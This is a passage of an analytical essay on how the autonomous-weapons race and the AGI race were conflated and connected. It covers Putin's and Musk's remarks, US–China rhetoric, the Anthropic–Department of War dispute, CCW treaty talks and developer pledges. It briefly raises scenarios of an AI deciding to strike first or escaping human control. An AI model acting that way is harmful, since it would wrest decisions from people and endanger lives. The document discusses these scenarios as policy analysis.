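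On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, President Vladimir Putin told students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side that lost its drones would have to surrender. He said Russia would not want anyone to have a monopoly on AI, and would share its knowledge if it took the lead, as it shared nuclear technology.

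Putin's remark about ruling the world was repeated much more widely than the rest. By itself, it sounds like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Alongside the remark about drones, it sounds more like a forecast about armies. Putin did not say what kind of AI he meant, and he may have meant nothing more precise than that AI would make a country rich and strong. People who feared either race and people who wanted a bigger budget could all quote him as evidence that a race had begun.

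Musk replied on Twitter three days later that he thought competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it concluded that striking first was the most likely way to win.

These two posts join the races in a few dozen words. Musk begins with rivalry between states and ends with a machine that decides on war, but he does not say how one would lead to the other. There are at least two possibilities. A government might give a fairly simple program authority over its weapons, and the program might misjudge an attack. This would resemble Walsh's "flash wars" and would not require AGI. Or a government might build a machine that could plan a whole war and then lose control of it, which is closer to Skynet. The remedies differ, since keeping a person in charge of the weapons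 would prevent the first case but might not be enough in the second.

Two weeks earlier, Musk had signed the company founders' letter about an arms race in particular weapons. His posts were about competition for AI "superiority" in general, which no weapons treaty could prevent. Putin became one of the four political leaders mentioned most often in articles that used the Georgetown researchers' frames, along with Trump, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping.

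### The rival becomes China

CSET began its 2020 study with three headlines. *Wired* published "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" in August 2017. *The Wall Street Journal* followed in March 2018 with "The New Arms Race in AI", and Bloomberg that November with "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race". None of the headlines refers to a weapon or AGI. The race is between countries, and its object is AI in the first two headlines and unstated in Bloomberg's.

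Specialists linked the two races in their footnotes. The CSET researchers wrote that calling technological competition an "AI arms race" affects policy, security and international cooperation. The first work they cite for this is *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, and the others include articles about the United States and China. The researchers also warned that great powers may neglect safety if they think they are in an arms race. This is the reasoning of the 2013 model, but the model describes teams rather than great powers. Applying it to great powers may well be right, but that requires an argument, longer than a footnote allows, about whether armies and governments behave like the teams in the model.

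Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017. That year China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS then compared the contest to the space race.

Speakers differed on what the winner would gain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was talking about markets when he told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The US defence secretary, Mark Esper, was concerned with military strength, and in 2019 he cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, members of the Biden administration became worried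 about AGI. Ideas such as "fast takeoff" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular among policymakers, who concluded that America had to build AGI first.

What counted as winning the race changed again under Trump. Several of his officials did not believe that AGI was near. For David Sacks, then his AI adviser, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". A country could win in this sense by selling chips abroad, whereas the Biden officials thought that selling them to the wrong customers could cost a country the race.

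This is the clearest case of several races sharing one name. The opponent was the same in each, so speakers could move from one goal to another without appearing to change the subject. It also helped that people now used "arms race" for competition that didn't involve weapons. Fortune (2024) reported the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's fears of espionage at American AI laboratories, and suggested that the United States might be "locked in a new arms race" with China over AGI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The word "war" was less metaphorical in Wang's case because Scale AI also had contracts with the Pentagon.

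Some of this language spread as people moved between institutions. Transformer mentions Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and colleagues published their model. He later overlapped at CSET and the White House science office with others who helped establish the 2022 limits on chip exports to China. The account is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for Transformer, whose main funder also funded CSET and placed AI fellows in Washington. It is still an argument about influence, and ideas can become popular in Washington for many reasons, of which the arrival of ChatGPT was a powerful one.

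### Altman's "AGI Manhattan Project"

The idea that China was racing for AGI in particular reached American officials early. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China. To keep pace, he said, OpenAI would need government funding in the billions of dollars. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's account of the magazine's report.

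If the report is accurate, Altman merged the two races more completely than any headline writer did. OpenAI's actual competitors were other laboratories, above all DeepMind, but he presented a foreign government as the competitor and so turned a company's race into a national one. He also named China's supposed project after the Manhattan Project, which produced the first nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong had used almost the same phrase as a warning in 2011, whereas Altman gave the project as a reason for America to spend more.

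Little evidence suggests that the Chinese project existed. Transformer describes no concerted effort by China's government, even years later, to gather the computing power that such a project would need. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Both sources date from well after 2017, and a secret project might leave few traces, so the evidence cannot show what Altman knew or believed at the time. The official's verdict comes from one unnamed person, though an intelligence official is better placed than most to judge such a claim.

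The story suggests that some people merged the two races out of self-interest, not just carelessness. "Arms race" gave journalists a stronger headline, but a company could gain money or relief from regulation by persuading politicians that its own race was also the country's. Still, many people who spoke of a race with China probably believed there was one, and by the 2020s some Chinese companies did say they were pursuing AGI.

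### When all AI became "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 the US government blurred a related distinction on purpose. At a July 2025 summit called "Winning the AI Race", Trump had said of the name "artificial intelligence", "I can't stand it", and asked for a new one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit*. On 29 September he signed an order to replace the term, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the order the same day. Federal agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, reports and websites.

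The order changes the name but not what it means. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing legal definition of AI. That covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. It includes spam filters and would include the targeting software in an autonomous weapon, though neither is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

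Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing definitions stay unchanged "for now". A definition limited to the most capable systems would reduce the confusion, but agencies would then need another word for everything else.

Government usage varied at first. Giella found a State Department page that called an economic security initiative a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, defended the older distinction between ordinary AI and something far beyond it, predicting that Congress would use the new term only for a model that was close to superintelligence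 or had reached it.

The new name matters most when people propose rules. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he meant a technology that could escape human control. As the executive branch uses the word, a ban on superintelligence would include every spam filter in the country. Wang, who had moved to Meta since his advertisement about winning the AI war, warned that people could hardly expect to control a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than themselves. A civil servant who followed the order would have to use the same term for that machine and for mail-sorting software.

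## Were the two races connected in fact?

People who spoke of a single "AI arms race" could still have been right if each race was driving the other. A rough test is whether one race would have continued if the other had stopped. DeepMind and OpenAI would still have been trying to build AGI if every state had given up autonomous weapons in 2018, and Turkish engineers could still have built the Kargu if both laboratories had closed. By this test, the races were mostly separate when people began to speak of them as one. They are harder to separate in 2026, because armed forces now use the same general-purpose models that the leading companies are racing to improve.

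### The case for separation

A drone that selects its own targets needs only narrow AI, so a company can specialise in such weapons without trying to build AGI. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race*, from April 2026, describes a growing contest between China, the United States, Russia and others. It includes a photograph of Fury, an autonomous aircraft that the American defence company Anduril had recently begun to produce. Anduril makes weapons, not general-purpose language models, and its competition with Chinese manufacturers would be much the same if nobody wanted AGI.

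The Times reporters wrote about AI-backed "weapons and military systems", a wider subject than autonomous weapons. CSET's *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), a short notice of their article, describes its subject as AI-powered autonomous weapons. The difference matters because general-purpose AI has entered the wider category much faster than it has entered autonomous weapons.

The danger from autonomous weapons is also nearer than the danger from superintelligence and depends on fewer assumptions about technology, as Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. Machine learning already lets armies replace soldiers in many roles, and someone who thinks AGI is impossible can still worry about that.

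The likely scale of harm differs too. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a response to the 2017 film, lists four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk: drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, armies adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, and AGI arrives late compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing. On this analysis, the last condition makes the two catastrophes closer to alternatives than to stages of one process.

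The one-dollar price matters because it would make killing everyone on Earth affordable for many states. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute guessed that mass production could bring the price of a small killer drone down to $100. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (2020), he then assumed that half the drones would fail and that delivery would double the cost, which gives $400 per death. At that rate, killing everyone would cost more than $3 trillion even if nobody fought back. With one-dollar drones, it would cost about $33 billion.

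Some critics of the film said it distracted from what they considered the real risk, AI that improves itself without limit. Journalists have made the reverse complaint. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accuses the technology world of inventing doomsdays while ignoring a real danger of war between nuclear powers. Both complaints make sense only if the dangers are separate enough to compete for attention.

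### Project Maven and a shared technology

Google was the best-known link between the two races in this period. In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with software. Google supplied some of the AI. In spring 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

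Peter Asaro, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, welcomed the decision. Stanford CIS's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* quotes him as saying that the decision slowed a potential arms race over autonomous weapons. He also thought Google had a commercial motive, since the company depends on people trusting it with their data.

Maven's software marked objects for human analysts and did not attack anything, so it was quite different from the weapons in the 2015 letter. A program that finds lorries in aerial video also brought DeepMind no closer to AGI. In 2018, the two races relied on the same kind of neural network, similar chips and people with the same training, but they were not building the same product.

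The two races are now connected. After Google left Maven, the data company Palantir built it into a much larger system. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes a *Financial Times* report that Palantir's Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's language model Claude, gave the Pentagon a real-time dashboard for its operations in Iran. Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the system already had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Claude is also one of the leading models in the commercial race. When Anthropic improves it to keep ahead of OpenAI and Google, the armed forces can get a better planning tool without paying for a separate weapons programme.

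The *Financial Times* also reported that the Pentagon struck more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days, about one every three minutes. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that people make the final decisions. The pace does not prove that some strikes went unexamined, because many officers can work at once and planners may have chosen many of the targets beforehand. But it shows how a general-purpose model could weaken human control without being connected to a weapon. Ferguson thinks the press almost certainly exaggerated AI's importance in the campaign.

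### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

In February 2026 the American government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, quarrelled over autonomous weapons. A federal judge set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

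In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's worries "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

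Amodei refused on 26 February, but on narrower grounds than the signatories of 2015 would have given. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and he had offered to help make the systems more reliable. Amodei was applying Walsh's worry about "stupid AI" to some of the most capable models in the world. Better engineering could remove this objection, as Russell had warned about arguments from accidental targeting.

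The department denied that it wanted such weapons. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", Fox News reported. Human involvement is a weaker standard than meaningful human control, because an officer who launches a swarm is involved even if the drones then choose whom to kill. A promise to stay within the law would not have ruled out autonomous weapons either, because no treaty specifically bans them.

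On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August a California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a parallel case under a different law. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon could therefore continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. The majority thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work.

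Anthropic petitioned for further review on 13 October. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case. The Washington ruling stands for now.

The dispute shows a connection between the two races that hardly existed in 2018. Several companies now offer similar general-purpose models, so a government that dislikes one company's limits can turn to its competitors, as Hegseth reminded Amodei. The commercial race therefore puts pressure on companies' weapons restrictions. Anthropic did not give way, but refusing now has worse consequences than in 2018, when Google could leave Maven without the government declaring it a danger to national security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen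 Henderson, warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Does military rivalry make AI less safe?

The argument that the two races were separate is weakest where it treats misuse as the danger of one race and loss of control as the danger of the other. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told American national security officials in May 2018 to expect to lose control of some of what they created. His report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers AI, autonomous systems and synthetic biology.

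In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig grants that the United States has good reasons to seek better technology than its opponents, above all to deter them. But he argues that deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. New systems are complex and opaque, and they interact in ways their designers do not foresee. Other countries soon copy them, often with lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. He therefore expects each American advance to increase the risk of accidents, including accidents abroad that harm Americans. He also doubts that keeping "humans in the loop", the campaigners' own remedy for autonomous weapons, helps much, and expects it to help less over time.

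The race Danzig describes differs slightly from the one in the 2013 model because he expects accidents even if the leader is careful. Aguirre gives a reason why rivalry itself might reduce control. An army wants its weapons to behave predictably for its own commanders, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. The army also wants its weapons to react faster than the enemy's. Both sides may end up with weapons whose actions nobody can predict or stop in time.

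So far, this shows only that the two races are alike. A connection would also require military urgency to affect the companies that build general AI, and there is some evidence that it does. In the section of his January memorandum that introduced the "any lawful use" rule, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Ferguson reports that Shyam Sankar of Palantir wants the armed forces to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time to learn how a model fails in battle. But armies also have their own reason for caution, because an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers beside it, and Amodei appealed to this interest.

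Secrecy may be a slower but more important connection between the two races. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that the military value of machine learning will restrict the exchange of ideas among researchers. If it does, the companies racing to AGI will know less about one another's progress. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden progress, a weapons race could make the AGI race more dangerous even if no AGI company built a weapon.

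### When a state expects AGI to win wars

If even one government expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, or thinks its rival expects this, it has a reason to treat the AGI race as an arms race, whatever the companies intend. This is true even if the expectation is wrong.

Some prominent people in the field have encouraged governments to think this way. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* covers a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want governments to give advanced AI the same priority as the nuclear arms race. Their proposed doctrine is "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power deters the others from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues against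 relying on deterrence, because states that regard defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a probable catastrophe will race anyway and accept the danger as a "cost of doing business".

Ferguson applies this reasoning to China. He expects the United States to reach AGI first and calls Beijing's resulting insecurity rational. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that was 27 years old. He estimates that the United States would have such models at least six months before China. He fears that China might act before it becomes more vulnerable, perhaps by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

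This is the strongest link in theory, but it does not involve autonomous weapons. In Ferguson's account, Beijing would fear a rival's lead in general-purpose AI, which could threaten China through its computer networks without drones. The AGI race would become part of the wider military rivalry between two states, and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would leave most of the fear in place.

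The evidence that states already behave like this is weaker. Ferguson infers Xi Jinping's thinking from American conduct and from an article in which China's state security chief called for more research on the risks of frontier technologies, not from any Chinese plan for AGI. Better AI has not brought the United States anything like dominance so far. Ferguson says it helped American forces hit many targets in Iran and deplete their stocks of some munitions very quickly. Yet in June 2026 they still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and mines. AGI might change this, but the war is a poor argument for racing towards it.

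### Would a weapons treaty be good practice?

Aguirre proposed a more hopeful link. In his post, written for people who worried about extinction and thought autonomous weapons mattered less, he argued that an agreement on such weapons would be a "dry-run" for governing AGI. Rival military powers would have to agree on which decisions people may hand to machines, and the institutions for that will take time to build. Existing bodies such as the OECD deliberately exclude military questions because this makes agreement easier, so they get no practice with the questions that would matter most in a race between states.

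Aguirre listed many similarities between the two problems. Both invite racing and secrecy, and in both, early systems are dangerous because they are incompetent and later ones because they are competent. These similarities made the practice relevant, but he also needed to show it was feasible. He thought it was the easiest available "win", because most AI researchers opposed a race in autonomous weapons, the public disliked the weapons, and no strong lobby wanted them.

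A reader who replied to the post doubted this, arguing that defence companies could become that lobby and that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. The reader was also unsure that the landmine treaty had taught anyone much about AGI, and pointed out that the aim for AGI was safe development, so a ban seemed an odd way to prepare for it. Aguirre answered that the biological weapons treaty was a better comparison, and that nobody was seriously proposing to ban every kind of autonomous weapon.

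Events since 2020 have supported the reader's view on feasibility. Anduril now has a factory for autonomous aircraft, the American government has punished a supplier for refusing one military use, and the treaty talks have not produced a treaty. Aguirre's comparison with biological weapons is also less reassuring than he meant it to be, because the Soviet Union thoroughly violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

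It is less clear how much would carry over to an agreement on AGI if a weapons treaty did succeed. The treaty's inspectors would look at what armies buy and use, while an AGI agreement would have to cover what companies develop in data centres, perhaps years before anyone uses it. The collection by Perry World House and RAND argues that traditional arms control does not suit AGI, and suggests new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That is a reason not to reuse a weapons treaty's text or inspection methods, but it leaves open Aguirre's more modest hope that officials who had once reached an agreement about AI with their rivals would find the next one easier.

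### Ferguson's companies and superpowers

In June 2026 Ferguson also described two AI races, but his were a race between about five companies and a race between the United States and China. He compared the companies to the five Mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator controls. He compared the rivalry between the two countries to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union before the Cuban missile crisis.

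The older pair of races had different goals, one to build autonomous weapons and the other to build general AI. Ferguson's two races have much the same goal, the most capable general-purpose AI, but companies compete in one and superpowers in the other. He thus splits in two the single AGI race of the 2013 model, whose "teams" could be either. Autonomous weapons no longer have a separate race and appear, along with cyberattacks and targeting software, as one of the things a superpower might do with its lead.

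The dangers also differ from those of the older pair. Ferguson wants the companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, mainly because criminals, "lunatics" and hostile states will use them. This is the fear of spread from the 2015 letter, applied to chatbots instead of drones. He raises loss of control at the end, warning that an "alien intelligence" of our own making could destroy humanity if both races continue unchecked.

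Ferguson's division fits 2026 better in one respect, because it accounts for a company such as Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers while urging Washington to keep its lead over China. He also thinks the races are connected, and that an arms control agreement between the superpowers would reduce the need for American companies to compete so ruthlessly. But a division into five companies and two superpowers doesn't obviously include the Turkish firm that built the Kargu, or the warlord who might buy a container of cheap drones. An agreement between Washington and Beijing on their most advanced models would do little about either.

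## What cooperation did each race call for?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted states to agree on a treaty and comply with it. People who worried about the AGI race wanted looser cooperation, in which developers would trust one another enough not to rush and the winner would share its gains. By December 2026 states had no treaty and the leading AI companies were still racing, but both efforts had produced promises, some better designed than others.

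### Why states arm when both would rather not

A ban requires each state to give up a weapon on the understanding that its rivals will do the same. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. States A and B each choose whether to build autonomous weapons ("arm") or not ("refrain"). In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B refrains | B arms |
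|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state gets 3 points if both refrain from arming and only 2 if both arm. But whatever B does, A gains a point by arming, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B refrains and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. B is in the same position, so both arm. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one that supporters of racing see in the competition for AGI.

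A treaty can change the outcome if each state will arm as soon as it catches its rival cheating. Suppose A signs and then arms in secret. It gets 4 if B doesn't notice, but only 2 if B finds out and arms as well. If p is the chance that B finds out, A gets 4 − 2p on average by cheating and 3 by keeping the treaty. So A gains by cheating whenever p is below one half.

Poor inspection also drives honest states out of a treaty. If q is the chance that B is already cheating unnoticed, staying in the treaty is worth 3 − 2q to A. Leaving openly, after which both states arm, is worth 2. A should therefore leave once it thinks B is more likely than not to be cheating, even if B is complying.

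The chance of discovery is probably low for autonomous weapons, because the autonomy lies in software. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and track fuel, but someone inspecting a drone would find the same airframe, camera and explosive whether or not the software waits for a person to approve each attack. The owner could also install a different version after the inspection.

The signatories of the 2015 letter were in effect disputing the 4 points that the table gives for arming alone. Russell had told diplomats that cheap autonomous weapons would make even the strongest states less safe. If he is right, arming alone may be worth less than mutual restraint, say 2.5 points. A would then arm only out of fear that B was arming. With these numbers, A should refrain as long as it sees less than a one-in-three chance of that. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons fits this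 version of the game, because he did not wait for the Soviet Union. Judging by their conduct in Geneva, the American and Russian governments do not think it fits autonomous weapons.

### Twelve years of talks

CCW members held informal talks from 2014 and formal ones from 2017, and in 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. At their 2021 review conference, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, and left open whether it would be binding.

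The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was the next chance to start negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that shortly before the conference, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A bloc of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol.

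*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a supporter of a treaty, describes a conference that went badly from the start. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", and nobody seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was still a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the rest of the disputed wording.

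The expert group has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, Jurist reports. The United States argued for voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Most other governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

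Many states supported a treaty, but not the ones whose votes mattered. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is slightly stronger than Jurist's description of the same count, which includes states that are only open to negotiating. Even so, 98 is a large number at a conference of a treaty with 128 members. Edwards writes that the campaign also counts 130 supporters worldwide and only about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

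The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of FLI called it "an empty agreement", which seems closer to the truth. The experts' mandate has gone from formulating elements of an instrument in 2023 to elaborating an instrument now, which is some progress, but every member can still veto whatever the experts write.

Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules must seek them elsewhere, as they did with landmines. In 1996, CCW members tightened their rules on landmines without banning them, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they finished a ban the following year. The UN General Assembly is another possible forum, since it decides by vote. In December 2024, 166 states voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and three voted against.

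A treaty without the major powers would still be worth having. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, yet it made landmines disreputable and much harder to sell. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise discredit drone makers that hope to export to warlords, and make their products much harder to sell. But the signatories of the 2015 open letter expected rivalry between major powers to drive mass production, and a treaty without those powers would not restrain that rivalry.

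### A pledge without governments

Without waiting for the diplomats, FLI published a pledge on 18 July 2018 whose signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations, including DeepMind, and about 2,400 individuals signed it. They also asked governments for laws against the weapons, and said they were binding themselves because such laws did not exist.

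The pledge required more of its signatories than the open letter had. Russell had said that a researcher could sign the letter and go on working for the armed forces, but a signatory of the pledge gave up work on autonomous weapons. A company that refrains alone also risks less than a state does. It mostly risks losing a contract, while State A in the table risks defeat.

For the same reason, one company's refusal achieves little if another will take the work. The pledge probably did more to stigmatize such weapons than to keep anyone from getting them. It has no inspectors and no end date, and most of its signatories had no plans to build weapons. Attitudes in the industry have also changed since then. In February 2025 Google dropped its own rule against building AI for weapons, and Demis Hassabis, who had signed the pledge, was one of the two executives who announced the new policy. Google's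 rule had been broader than the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, so dropping the rule did not break the pledge.

### Making it acceptable to lose

In their 2013 model of the AGI race, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. Developers could therefore merge their projects, which leaves fewer teams, or lower enmity, so that each team minds less if a rival wins.

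Bostrom's common good principle, that superintelligence should serve all of humanity, is a way to lower enmity. In *Superintelligence*, he suggested that a company could start by promising to share with everyone any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs the company very little when it is made, because hardly anyone expects profits to reach the ceiling.

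However, a company that promises to share lowers its rivals' enmity rather than its own, so the promise makes the race safer only if the rivals believe it. OpenAI's cap on shareholders' returns shows how hard that is. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, describes the cap as a way to keep the company from being tempted to "capture value without bound" and deploy something catastrophic. OpenAI abandoned the cap when it reorganised in 2025, so a rival that had relied on it would have been wrong, although some of the gains may still reach the public because OpenAI's charitable foundation kept a large stake.

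Mergers have had less success. The number of serious competitors has grown since 2015, often because founders distrusted an existing one. Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. Dario Amodei and other OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each founder could argue that a careful newcomer makes the world safer, but in the 2013 model this is true only if the newcomer's caution outweighs the pressure an extra team puts on the others.

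### The Tokyo workshop

On 13 October 2017, GoodAI, a Czech company that was itself trying to build general AI, brought invited participants together in Tokyo to discuss the race. Its employees Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote up the results. The fourteen participants included Jaan Tallinn, researchers from two Cambridge centres that study the future of AI, and academics from Tokyo and Beijing.

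They thought that any cooperation required trust, and that developers earn trust by being predictable. A developer that is open about its values and goals, and then acts consistently, is easier to form an alliance with. According to Rosa and colleagues, they also wanted developers to be able to accept losing the race. To make that possible, they suggested the veil of ignorance, which Joshua Greene had also used to defend the Asilomar principle on the common good. Developers who assume that somebody else will win have a selfish reason to write fair rules.

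The participants were not sure that they wanted to stop the race. Some argued that competition can focus effort, so it might be better to guide it. The participants also worried that frightening press coverage would lead to excessive regulation, which people would then evade. The race would be dangerous if one developer could get years ahead and keep a monopoly, but less so if several advanced together in small steps, as in the early space race. They assumed that the competition in 2017 was still over narrow AI and that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years, but people in Washington were talking about one well before then.

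The participants could not answer some of their best questions, such as how to make the winner keep its earlier agreements, or what to do if an unknown developer refused to cooperate. They noted that the armed forces and big companies would have to be involved, but none of the participants came from OpenAI, DeepMind or a defence ministry. GoodAI planned to put the questions to the public in a competition from January 2018. It could collect ideas this way, but the people who would have to carry them out were not part of these discussions.

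### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the most specific promise by a developer in its Charter, published in April 2018. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

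This promise is unusual for a company, and it fits the race model well. When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the second team withdraws, the leader need only stay ahead of the third, and that lead may be much larger. The leader also gains the second team's staff and computers. OpenAI was in effect announcing that its enmity towards a careful rival was close to zero.

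The conditions, however, leave OpenAI a lot of room to keep competing. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and competitors tend to think poorly of each other's precautions. It also has to estimate how close the rival is, although rivals hide their progress. The promise applies only if somebody else gets close first, so two careful companies that are equally close could each wait for the other to withdraw. OpenAI also wrote in the same document that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a standing reason not to fall behind.

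OpenAI referred to the clause again in 2023, describing it as a way to give itself good incentives. In April 2026 its chief executive published a new statement that omits the clause. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right about the company's intentions, but OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, and in June 2026 the Charter on its website still included the clause.

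*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) partly replaces the Charter's commitment with an expectation that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is weaker than the Charter because it doesn't specify what would trigger that cooperation. But it suits a close race better, because all the companies would slow down together and no company would have to lose or decide who is ahead.

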